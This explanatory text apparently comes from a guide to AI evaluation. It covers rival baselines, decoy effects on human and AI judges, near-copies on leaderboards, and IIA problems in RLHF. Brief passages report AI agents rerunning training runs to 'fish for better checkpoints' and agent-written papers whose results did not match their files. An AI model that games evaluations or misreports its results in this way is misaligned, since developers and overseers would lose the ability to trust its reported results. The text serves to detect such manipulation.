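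A searcher can also have the right idea and fail to make it work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports that three of four attempts at fully automated research broke down during implementation or evaluation. A developer should also check an agent's summary before accepting it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 117 papers by three AI agents and found results that didn't match the agents' own files in 5% of one agent's papers and 77% of another's. After a failed search, a developer can use the code and logs to check whether the searcher gave the most promising rivals a fair trial.

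### Rivals that overfit the test data

A developer whose design has just lost may reasonably object that the searcher tried hundreds of rivals and kept the luckiest. Suppose a searcher tests 100 rivals on 1,000 enquiries, and each rival has a true rate of 74%, the same as the new design's. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 100 will score about 77.5% on average and seem to beat the design by 3.5 points.

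AI agents can do this deliberately. In Epoch AI's test, both models reran nearly identical training runs to benefit from random variation, and Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". As with tuning, the fix is to test the chosen rival and no other rival on new data, which is the third step of the loop. The design also has to be tested on the new data, because its developer may have spent months improving it on the old data.

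Choosing a rival on separate data gives one nearly as strong as choosing with hindsight. When Ellington and colleagues picked one attempt per task by its score on held-out training data, the mean strength on the test data was 0.92. Picking with hindsight would have given 0.93, and the median attempt 0.88. The held-out scores were too high in two-thirds of the attempts, so they were useful for choosing a rival but not for reporting its strength.

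If the loop runs for many rounds, the final test data also become less reliable, because the developer and the searcher learn something about them from each result. The agency can avoid this by setting aside a new batch of enquiries for every round.

### A target that keeps moving

The search can end even though new models appear every few months. The developer can set a closing date for rivals and state that date in the claim. A buyer has to decide on a particular day, and a rival that was not yet on sale would not have helped.

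Searchers also improve, so a failed search becomes weaker evidence over time. While Epoch AI was preparing its results, companies released newer models that already seemed to know the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method. This ruined the test as a measure of invention, but it would have helped someone who only wanted to find the strongest rival.

How soon to search again depends on how bad it would be to have the wrong design. An agency that can switch systems in an afternoon might look at new rivals as they appear. An agency about to sign a three-year contract could insist on a new search each year, paid for by the supplier, and the right to leave if a feasible rival wins.

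## Checking whether the options offered sway the judges

A search for rivals gives a developer more options to show to judges, many of them weak. A weak option doesn't affect the other options' scores on a fixed test, but when people or AI judges choose among several options, it can change the odds between two strong ones, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Sometimes it also raises the share of choices that one of the strong options gets, which violates regularity too. Psychologists have mainly studied three such patterns.

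### Attraction, compromise and similarity

In the attraction effect, an option gains when someone adds a clearly worse version of it. Simonson and Tversky, in *Choice in Context*, offered one group of people $6 or a good pen, and offered another group a poor pen as well. Kruis, Maris and colleagues (2020), in *Deviations of rational choice*, give the results:

| Options offered | $6 | Good pen | Poor pen |
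|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 64% | 36% | not offered |
| Three | 52% | 46% | 2% |

Almost nobody chose the poor pen, but adding it raised the good pen's share by ten percentage points, which breaks regularity. The odds of choosing the good pen over the money also rose from 0.56 to 0.88, which breaks IIA. Researchers call the good pen the target, the money the competitor and the poor pen the decoy.

A violation of regularity is stronger evidence than a violation of IIA that the options offered are swaying people. As Simonson and Tversky point out, if everyone picks the option they value most, a new option can only take people away from the old ones. But it can take more people from one old option than from another and so change the odds between them, which means that a group of perfectly consistent people can violate IIA.

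In the compromise effect, an option gains from being in the middle. Kruis and colleagues describe an experiment with cameras, with roughly these shares:

| Options offered | Cheap, basic camera | Mid-priced camera | Expensive, advanced camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 50% | not offered |
| Three | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The odds of choosing the mid-priced camera over the cheap one doubled, which breaks IIA. Regularity holds because neither camera's share rose. Fixed rankings could produce this table only if everyone who picked the expensive camera ranked the cheap one second and the mid-priced one last. Few people who want an advanced camera would rank them that way, so it is more plausible that being the middle option made the mid-priced camera more appealing.

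In the similarity effect, a new option takes votes mainly from the option it resembles. The economist Gerard Debreu gave the classic example in 1960, as a thought experiment about a person choosing a recording:

| Options offered | Debussy quartet | Beethoven symphony, first conductor | Same symphony, second conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 60% | 40% | not offered |
| Three, if IIA held | 43% | 29% | 29% |
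| Three, as most people would expect | 60% | 20% | 20% |

A second recording of the same symphony should split Beethoven's share and leave Debussy's unchanged. This doubles the odds of choosing Debussy over the first Beethoven recording, from 1.5 to 3, so it violates IIA but not regularity. Kruis and colleagues note that later experiments confirmed this intuition. If the shares describe a group of listeners, this can happen without anyone changing their mind. The same can happen on a leaderboard when a company enters near-copies of one model.

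### How a decoy could help a favoured design

Suppose officials at the benefits agency choose a system from a table of test results. The new design is faster, but the older model with the careful prompt resolves slightly more enquiries. The developer then adds the previous release of the new design to the table. The times and the third system are invented for this example.

| System | Enquiries resolved | Average time to answer |
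|---|---|---|
| New design | 74% | 5 seconds |
| Older model, careful prompt | 75% | 12 seconds |
| New design, previous release | 71% | 8 seconds |

The previous release is worse than the new design in both columns. It is less accurate than the careful prompt but faster, so the careful prompt doesn't clearly beat it. An official looking for a reason to choose can now say that the new design beats another option in every way, but can't say the same of the careful prompt.

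The developer could also use the compromise effect by listing a basic version that answers even faster than the new design but resolves fewer enquiries. The new design would then be in the middle on both speed and accuracy, and look like the sensible choice. Showing a product that nobody can buy may also help. Kruis and colleagues describe an experiment in which people split evenly between two paper clips. Another group first saw a third clip that was better than both but more like one of them. After learning that it was unavailable, about 80% chose the clip that resembled it. A company that previews its next model beside its current one might get a similar benefit.

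Developers can create the conditions for an attraction effect without bad intentions. They naturally compare a new release with the last one, and an ablation, which removes one part of a design, is usually a worse version of the full design. These comparisons are harmless on a fixed test, but the effect can arise when judges see an ablation next to the new design and its main rival.

### Does the attraction effect occur outside the laboratory?

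Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the attraction effect in 1982. According to Rath and colleagues, regularity had until then been the only standard condition on choice that no data had contradicted. Early experiments on the effect used simple made-up products, such as beers described only by price and a taste rating.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that the attraction effect depends on describing the options in numbers. In several of their 38 studies, some people saw a choice in numbers and others saw the same choice in pictures. For gambles, for example, the chance of winning was shown either as a percentage or as the shaded part of a wheel.

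| Choice | How people saw one attribute | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first study | Number | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles, first study | Wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, second study | Number | 21% | 37% |
| Gambles, second study | Wheel | 34% | 35% |
| Televisions | Number | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Photograph | 53% | 35% |

In total, they found a significant attraction effect in four of five comparisons that described everything in numbers, and in two of five that added pictures or words to the numbers. They found none in the 27 studies where people judged at least one attribute more directly, for instance by tasting a drink or looking at a photograph. Those 27 include failed attempts to replicate five earlier experiments with realistic products, two of them from Simonson and Tversky's paper.

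Sometimes the decoy even hurt the target, which researchers call a repulsion effect. Normal grape Kool-Aid's share fell from 53% to 39% when a diluted version was added, although this could be chance. In the clearest case, the share of Volvic bottled water fell from 70% to 52% when people could also choose a brand called Duck Fart Spring Water.

Frederick and colleagues tested for a breach of regularity, meaning a rise in the target's own share when the decoy is added. This is a strict test, because a decoy can shift the odds between the target and its competitor without raising the target's share. In their hotel study, the target's share fell from 70% to 67% and its competitor's fell from 30% to 20%, so the odds moved towards the target. With only 129 people, that shift could easily be luck, but it shows that a negative result on their test doesn't rule out a breach of IIA.

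Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the effect, using 23 kinds of product, and found 11 reliable effects. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce four or five significant results in 91 tests.

Huber and colleagues replied that the effect appears only under certain conditions, which many of the failed studies had not met. According to Rath and colleagues' summary, the effect can fail in the following cases:

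- people already strongly prefer one of the two main options;
- they can't easily see that the decoy is worse than the target;
- they differ in how much they care about each attribute;
- they strongly like or dislike the decoy itself.

This explains some of the failures. Duck Fart water, for instance, probably provoked more dislike than a decoy should. But Rath and colleagues also cite a study of film choices that met all these conditions and found no effect. Even the reply supports much of the practical point, since a shop or a leaderboard will often fail to meet the conditions.

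In a 2025 paper, Rath and colleagues propose a further condition for the effect, that the target must clearly beat the decoy while the competitor does not. If a judge compares the options in pairs and counts wins, the target comes out ahead when it beats the decoy and the other two pairs are ties. If the competitor also beats the decoy, the target and the competitor have one win each, and the decoy gives neither an advantage.

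They tested this with shapes on a screen. In one task, people picked the star that would need the least sand to fill it out into a square, and in the other, they picked the largest rectangle. When people saw only two shapes at a time, they chose the target over the decoy more often than they chose the competitor over the decoy. The difference was 18 percentage points for stars but only 8.5 for rectangles. With all three shapes on the screen, 42 people chose the target star over its competitor 53.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. For 68 people judging rectangles, the figure was 50.0%. The pattern fits their explanation, but the two tasks also differed in other ways, such as difficulty.

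The other paper, *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025), analysed 3.6 million real wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain. It examined 20 pairs of popular wines in which one wine was cheaper and the other had better ratings. On days and in shops where the rest of the selection was, on average, both more expensive and lower rated than one of the pair, choices moved towards that wine by only one or two percentage points. The shift was much weaker among people who bought wine often.

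Nobody assigned wines to shops at random, so shops with different selections may also have had different customers. Devine and colleagues had to infer what was on the shelf from what other customers bought that day. Still, an effect of this size would explain why small studies of ordinary products often miss it.

A decoy is most likely to work when judges are nearly indifferent between the main options, don't know them well, and see their qualities as numbers. A purchasing table of scores and prices fits that description closely. Two long answers side by side are more like the drinks and photographs, so an attraction effect seems less likely there. These conclusions are inferred from shopping studies, none of which asked people to judge AI systems.

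### Decoys and AI judges

Early tests on language models gave mixed results. Itzhak and colleagues asked models to choose between products such as phones and frying pans, described by price and quality rating, with and without a decoy. Their score is the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it. The table shows scores for three of the seven models in their main comparison, and the score calculated for random choice.

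| Model | Score when the target was the dearer product | Score when the target was the cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| GPT-3, before instruction tuning | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Flan-T5, instruction-tuned | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral-Instruct, instruction-tuned | +0.24 | −0.03 |

A model that picks at random scores −0.17 because each option's share falls from a half to a third when the decoy is added. GPT-3's scores are therefore about what guessing would produce. An attraction effect should give positive scores in both columns, and none of the seven models had positive scores in both. Flan-T5 seems to have moved towards the cheaper product whichever product the decoy was supposed to help. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthened the bias, but these scores could also reflect a general change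 in how the models handled three options.

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found a more consistent effect. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. In the nursing example, one candidate had three years of experience in clinical decisions and six in patient care, and the other had the reverse. The decoy had two years in clinical decisions and five in patient care, which was less than the first candidate in both areas but more than the second in patient care.

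Averaged over all six orders of the candidates, the decoy raised the target's share for every job with both models, except for mechanical engineers with GPT-4. A warning in the prompt did not remove the effect. Candidates who were worse than both others had little influence, so adding a third candidate does not alone explain the effect. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit this by submitting a second, inferior CV under another name.

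Those models are now old. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, October 2026) reports a preregistered test of Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The researchers recorded their predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. Most of the texts were requests, such as messages from bank customers, that Jev had to sort by topic.

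For each text, Rajput and colleagues offered the model the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third label. They concentrated on texts where the model gave each of the first two labels at least a 5% probability. In about 300,000 calls, every kind of added label changed the odds between the first two by more than the model's ordinary variation from call to call. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability had this effect. The added label typically multiplied or divided the odds by 1.2 to 1.7.

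The shift was in the direction the similarity effect predicts. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer and raised the odds of the correct one by about 10%, whereas an attraction effect would have lowered those odds. A label similar to the correct answer made no detectable difference when it came last in the list.

This result shows that an AI judge's probabilities can depend on the list of options it sees. The distortion grew with the length of the list. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. The result doesn't show that current models are immune to decoys, because the added labels resembled one of the originals but were not inferior versions of it. Rajput and colleagues leave that test to later work. The texts also had correct answers, whereas a judge comparing two chatbots is often expressing a preference.

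### The with-and-without test

Anyone running a comparison can check whether an extra option is swaying the judges:

1. Randomly assign judges to see either the two main designs alone or the two designs plus the suspected decoy. If there are several extra options, test each one separately.
2. Give another group a placebo, a third option about as weak as the suspected decoy but worse than both main designs. If possible, give a further group a weak version of the competitor.
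3. Randomise the order and position of the options. With an AI judge, run every order and repeat identical calls to measure how much its answers vary by themselves.
4. Compare the odds between the two main designs across the groups, and check whether either design's own share rose.
5. Ask different judges to rate each design without seeing the others.

The change in the odds is easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale:

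shift = ln(odds with the extra option) − ln(odds without it)

A shift of zero means that the extra option made no difference to the odds. The table gives invented results for the enquiry line.

| Options shown | New design | Careful prompt | Third option | Odds, new to careful | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two designs | 60% | 40% | none | 1.5 | |
| With a weak version of the new design | 65% | 25% | 10% | 2.6 | +0.55 |
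| With a placebo | 54% | 36% | 10% | 1.5 | 0 |
| With a weak version of the careful prompt | 48% | 44% | 8% | 1.1 | −0.32 |

Here, the weak version of the new design acts as a decoy. The placebo gets just as many votes without changing the odds, so having a third option is not enough to explain the shift. The last row shows that adding a weak version of the careful prompt similarly improves the careful prompt's odds. If the placebo had also produced a shift of 0.55, the more likely cause would be that judges choose differently from longer lists.

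The test of the odds needs far fewer judges than the test of regularity. With these figures, about 250 judges per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change in odds, while the same chance of detecting the five-point rise in the new design's share would take about 1,500 per group. Detecting a one-point shift, as in the wine data, would take nearly 40,000. AI judges make large samples affordable. Rajput and colleagues' main experiments cost less than $7.

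Rating each option in isolation keeps the other options from swaying the judge, but it can be less accurate than having the judge choose among them. When Rajput and colleagues asked a model a separate yes-or-no question about each label, adding labels had almost no effect on the scores, but the highest-scoring label was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the label the model chose from a list. Isolated ratings are therefore better for checking choices than for replacing them.

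The people who rate the options should not be the people who choose between them. In one of Frederick and colleagues' television studies, people who only looked at photographs before choosing showed no significant attraction effect. Among those who also rated the picture quality before choosing, the decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. Rating first may have turned a choice between pictures into a choice between numbers. It made no such difference in a study of gambles.

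### When a shift is not an error

A judge whose preference changes with the options offered may be reasoning well. The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home when offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option reveals something about the acquaintance. This differs from the earlier case of the polite guest and the last apple, where the options change what it means to take the apple without revealing anything new.

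Simonson and Tversky's experiments separate learning from earlier options from merely being swayed by them. Of the people who had first seen computers on which extra memory was expensive, 52% later chose to pay for more memory, compared with 18% of those who had seen it sold cheaply. That could be sensible, because people can use the earlier prices to judge what a good deal is. But the experiments found a similar effect when people chose between gifts of cash and shopping coupons, even though people learn little from other gifts about how much a coupon is worth to them.

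They also tried to rule out the possibility that an attraction effect occurs because the added option gives people new information. All participants examined the same five microwave ovens before choosing one. Half then chose between a small Emerson and a larger Panasonic, both at 35% off. The other half could also choose a still larger Panasonic at only 10% off. Adding that option raised the first Panasonic's share from 43% to 60%, although everyone already knew about the extra oven. With 60 people in each group, the evidence for the rise is fairly weak.

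People can also learn whether a decoy is a useful clue. Forsgren, Mandl and Karreskog Rehbinder (2025), in *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness*, paid 302 people to choose repeatedly among three shapes with different areas and prices. For some people, the shape with an inferior lookalike was usually the best buy, and for others it usually wasn't. In test rounds where the lookalike no longer helped to identify the best buy, people chose that shape more often if it had more often been the best buy before. Each ten-percentage-point increase in how often it had been the best buy added about 1.3 percentage points to its share of choices. Some of what looks like a fixed bias may therefore be a habit that helps people choose well in other settings.

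An agency can test for this by giving every group the information that the extra option might carry. In the earlier example, where a third answer gives the current income limit, the agency would repeat the test with that limit printed above the answers. If the third answer no longer changes the odds, claimants were probably using the information, and their choices with the limit shown are the better guide to which design to buy. If it still changes the odds, something else about it is affecting the choice, and the agency should rely on the comparison without the third answer.

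## How near-copies and weak entrants change rankings and learned preferences

Extra options can change a result even when they don't change any judge's opinion of the other options. A leaderboard combines many separate comparisons into one ranking, and the order can change when someone enters a weak design or a copy of a strong one. Training methods that learn from people's choices can go wrong in a similar way.

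### Average win rates

The simplest way to rank designs is to average each design's win rates against all the others. Suppose a new design wins 45% of votes against its strongest rival and 90% against each weak design, while the rival wins 85% against each weak design.

| Weak designs on the list | New design's average | Strongest rival's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 67.5% | 70% |
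| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 85.5% | 82% |

The new design loses to the rival however many weak designs are on the list, but it has the higher average when there are three or more. Its developer could produce this result by entering a few of its own old models.

A Bradley–Terry model prevents this only if one score per design fits all the results. A design with a higher score would then do better against every opponent, so no entrant could change the order. Here no set of scores fits, because the results against the weak designs imply that the new design should beat the rival about 61% of the time, but it wins 45%. If every pair has the same number of votes, the model ranks designs by average win rate, so it also wrongly ranks the new design above the rival.

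Copies can also distort predicted win rates without changing the ranking. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. When the list includes ten copies of B, Elo ratings predict that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Near-copies cause a different problem when people choose one option from a whole list, as in Debreu's example of the two Beethoven recordings. In a later version, half of a city's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Luce's Choice Axiom predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, but drivers have no reason to switch, so half still drive and a quarter take each bus.

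A ranking by first choices penalises an option that has a copy. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Oregon's 1934 election for governor. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. Together they won 182,442 votes, but the Democrat, Charles Martin, won the election with 116,677.

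When designs are scored by average win rate, copies of one design mainly affect the scores of the others, because each design's strength or weakness against the copied one is counted several times.

### Related models on Chatbot Arena

Companies often enter several versions and sizes of one model on a leaderboard. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether one score per model can describe the votes between such relatives. They took 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Without using the votes, they sorted every pair of models by how closely the two were related. They then added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley–Terry model:

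logit P(i beats j) = k × (s_i − s_j)

For unrelated models, k is 1. A higher k means that votes between two models are more one-sided than their scores imply.

| Kind of pair | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one laboratory | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against the same other models implied a win rate of 60.3%.

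A likely reason is that voters compare near-copies on the few details that differ. Suppose a voter dislikes bulleted lists. If both versions of a model use them, the dislike cancels out and a small improvement in accuracy can decide the vote. If the improved version is compared with an unrelated model that writes in paragraphs, the dislike could outweigh the improvement. The votes fit this explanation but can't prove it, because voters may also differ in which shared features of related models they care about.

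The multipliers exclude ties, which are more common between versions of one model (44% of votes) than between unrelated models (35%). When Bakshi and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena does, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller dataset from 2025 also gave multipliers above 1, but it had too few votes to establish the effect for each kind of pair.

Correcting for family relationships moved the average model on the leaderboard by only 2.2 Elo points, and no model by more than 8, because about 89% of the votes were between unrelated models. Someone choosing between two companies' models can therefore ignore this problem. A laboratory that wants to know how often its new version beats the old one should compare them directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Votes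 against other models left an error of about 2.5 percentage points, no matter how many were collected.

Arena presents only two answers at a time, so its votes can't show whether adding a third would change the odds between them. To test this, Bakshi and colleagues used four AI judges and eight inexpensive models' answers to 200 prompts. Each judge chose among a model's answer, a near-copy's answer and an outsider's answer. For comparison, each judge also saw sets in which an answer from an unrelated model of similar strength replaced the near-copy's.

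The near-copy raised the odds of choosing the outsider over the original model by about 10% (0.10 in log odds, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). This shift is in the same direction as the red-bus effect but much smaller. If the outsider and the original start at 50% each and all three answers are equally good, the near-copy takes about 18 percentage points from the original and 14 from the outsider. In the red-bus example, the second bus took 25 points from the first and none from the car.

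Even this small shift may come partly from pooling choices across prompts. If two related models are both good at code and bad at poems, they compete for the same votes on code, while the outsider wins on poems whether or not the near-copy is there. The total can then shift even if the judge satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) on every prompt. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, which could be chance, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect.

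### How extra options affect training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train language models on comparisons. People choose between answers, a reward model learns scores for the answers that fit those choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores. The reward model usually follows the Bradley–Terry formula, or Luce's rule when people choose from a longer list, so it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

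*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with three guesses at someone's favourite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline". If half of people prefer dogs, adding "feline" should take votes only from "cat". A model that assumes IIA and gives the three words equal scores predicts that each will get a third of the votes, as in the bus example.

The mistake can make training favour answers that fewer people want. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. Another copy of GPT-4 simulated people choosing between them and picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether it saw two answers or four.

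| Answers on offer | Share for each GPT-4 answer | Share for the GPT-3.5 answer | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each model | 70% | 30% | GPT-4 |
| Three from GPT-4, one from GPT-3.5 | about 23% | 30% | GPT-3.5 |

The three GPT-4 answers split the vote, so each one looked less popular than the GPT-3.5 answer. The reward model correctly predicted about 70% of choices in new pairs after training on pairs, but fewer than half after training on sets of four. The experiment used one question and simulated people, but the arithmetic would be the same for any group that splits its votes this way. Longer lists occur in practice, for example when a system suggests several replies and a member of staff picks one.

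Converting each choice from a long list into several pairs, which Xu and colleagues suggest might help, would not be enough here. In 100 choices, people pick the GPT-3.5 answer 30 times, and each pick counts as a win over three GPT-4 answers, for 90 wins. They pick a GPT-4 answer 70 times, but each pick counts as only one win over GPT-3.5. The pairs would therefore put GPT-3.5 ahead by 90 to 70. Asking people to rank all four answers would fix this, because each person who prefers informative answers would rank all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 answer, making the total 210 to 90 in GPT-4's favor.

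Some training methods fail even when people compare only two answers at a time. Inclusive learning, for example, is meant to make a model produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea, which has ten possible wordings, and 40% prefer another, which has 100. Following the calculation by Xu and colleagues, the trained model would express the more popular idea only about 13% of the time, because the method counts each wording as a separate option. Long answers usually have more equivalent wordings, so the method may favour them.

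Standard RLHF can also go wrong with pairs if the training data include a weak option. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to name a favourite colour. Of the simulated voters, 40% ranked the colours red, green, blue, and 60% ranked them blue, red, green.

| Colour | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Average with two colours | Average with green added |
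|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | | 40% | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Blue | 60% | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Green | 0% | 40% | | not offered | 20% |

The RLHF-trained model almost always answered blue when the data included only red and blue. When green was added, it almost always answered red, although no voter had changed their mind about red and blue. The average win rate is again the cause, because red beats green by more than blue does, and this raises red's average above blue's.

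This is consistent with the claim that RLHF assumes IIA, because the name covers two conditions. Xu and colleagues mean Luce's condition on the odds, which the reward model satisfies. In voting theory, IIA means that a group's choice between red and blue depends only on how each voter ranks those two, which isn't true of RLHF.

Red could be a sensible compromise, because every voter ranks it first or second, while 40% rank blue last. A developer who wants the majority's choice should worry about the switch to red, but one who wants an answer that few people dislike might welcome it. That second developer should then choose the other options deliberately, because they determine which answer looks like the compromise.

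### Mistaking which options a person had

A system that learns from choices also needs information about which options people were choosing from. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging catches her eye, without noticing the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

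The error comes from the formula that the robot uses. In a simplified form, the probability that someone picks c from a set C is

P(c | C) = exp(r(c)) / sum of exp(r(c′)) over every c′ in C

where r is the reward that the robot is trying to learn. If the robot wrongly includes a better option in C, it has to explain why the person turned that option down, and it does so by changing r.

Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on simulated maps containing lava. A simulated person who wanted short paths that avoided the lava demonstrated the best path available, and a robot inferred the person's preferences from it. Most errors about the options were harmless, but a few were disastrous. In the worst cases, the person had only bad paths to choose from, and the best of these was the worst path in the set the robot had assumed. The robot then concluded that the person wanted long paths through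 lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should lean towards assuming that people had many options. In their tests, this helped slightly on average when the person really did have the best option. But it would not help in the peanut case, where the robot wrongly assumed too many options.

Suppose the enquiry line suggests three answers, but a claimant's phone has room to show only the first. A click on that answer doesn't mean the claimant preferred it to the other two. Recording which answers were on the screen would remove much of the guesswork, although the claimant might still not have read them all.

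### Repairs and their costs

Researchers have proposed several ways to stop copies and weak entrants from changing a result. The table compares their effects on the winner, counting a win for either copy as a win for the original.

| Method | Can adding an exact copy change the winner? | Can adding a design that loses to all the others change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | Yes | Yes |
| Nash averaging | No | No |
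| Ranked pairs or Schulze voting | No | No |
| Clone-robust reward learning | No | Yes |
| Maximal lottery | No | No |

**Nash averaging**, from *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), rates each design by its results against the strongest mixture of designs on the list. This mixture is like a von Neumann winner, but uses log-odds instead of win rates. If several mixtures are unbeaten, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly.

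In the first example, the strongest rival beats every other design, so it gets all the weight. The new design's rating is ln(0.45 / 0.55), or about −0.20, no matter how many weak designs are on the list. Copies share the weight of the original. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If someone adds a copy of C, A and B keep a third of the weight each, while C and its copy get a sixth each. A plain average would put B first, because it would count B's win over C twice.

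However, the ratings can jump after a small change in results, and on a real leaderboard a few votes could be enough. In another example from the paper, two systems share almost all the weight while the first narrowly loses to the second. As soon as the first narrowly wins, it gets all the weight, and a third system that had been rated level with the others drops to an expected win rate of about 18%.

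Nash averaging can also select tests by giving weight to those that are hardest for the leading systems. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players on 54 Atari games, the human player tied for first with the best AI systems. The tie is weaker evidence of equal skill than it seems, because the method always ties every player with a positive weight for first. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* points out that the method can also ignore most of the available tests. Because the method sets the weights, an agency that particularly cares about disability benefits could not give those enquiries more weight.

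**Voting methods.** That paper treats each test as a voter that ranks the systems. This avoids comparing scores across tests, and the agency can give some tests more votes. The drawback is that rankings ignore margins, so a system that beats another by 40 points on one test but loses to it by 1 point on each of two others ranks lower.

The agency also has to choose a voting rule. Ranked pairs and Schulze voting resist copies and always pick the Condorcet winner, the system that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. But under either rule, a system can win in each of two groups of tests and still lose when the groups are combined. Ranking by average position, the Borda count, avoids that problem but is vulnerable to copies and can miss the Condorcet winner. No rule without randomness can both always pick the Condorcet winner and always keep a winner that two groups of tests agree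 on.

Resistance to copies doesn't guarantee that the better copy wins. Berker and colleagues give an example with 12 voters in which single transferable vote, a method that resists copies, elects one copy even though nine voters prefer the other. The method repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and passes its votes to those voters' next choices. Such a result would matter to a company's customers even if the company didn't mind which of its two models won. Resistance to copies also applies only when every voter ranks the copies next to each other, which is unlikely on a leaderboard with many voters.

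**Clone-robust reward learning** changes how the reward model is trained. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) weights each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Near-copies split the space around them, so together they count for little more than one answer. In an example with three answers, one had a weight of 0.375. Adding a near-copy of it brought the combined weight of the two to 0.42.

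The researchers tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model to simulate people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward. Adding near-copies to the data moved art into first place. With the weights, adding near-copies left the rewards about the same.

The proof assumes that people value similar answers similarly, so it depends on how the developer measures similarity. "You can claim this benefit" and "You can't claim this benefit" have nearly the same wording, but a claimant would not regard them as near-copies. The proof also needs many comparisons for each pair of answers, but in practice an answer may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers to address this shortage.

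The method also doesn't correct for weak entrants that are unlike everything else. If red, blue and green are equally far apart, they get equal weights and the result is the same as in standard training, so adding green would still change the winner from blue to red.

**Maximal lotteries.** In the colour experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained a second model with the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, which aims for a maximal lottery (a von Neumann winner). This model answered blue almost every time, whether or not the data included green. When the voters' preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF-trained model always gave the same colour.

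The comparison slightly favoured the second model, which learned directly from the percentage of voters who preferred each colour, while the RLHF-trained model relied on a reward model's estimates. This difference probably doesn't explain the switch to red, since the average win rates predict that switch. But win rates are very easy to measure for three one-word answers. A chatbot can give so many answers that nobody can measure the win rate for every pair, so a developer has to estimate most of them with another model, which can also make mistakes.

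A maximal lottery also ignores how strongly people feel. If 51% of claimants slightly prefer a brisk answer and 49% find it upsetting, the lottery always gives the brisk one. An agency that wants to avoid upsetting people would also need to ask how acceptable each answer is.

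## Testing against several baselines and reporting the result

After choosing and tuning the baselines, the developer has to test the new design against all of them. The right statistical test depends on whether the developer will claim that the design beats every listed baseline or at least one.

### Beating every baseline or at least one

A test can find a win that is only luck, or miss a real one. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none, which is 2.5% in each direction. They also aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size.

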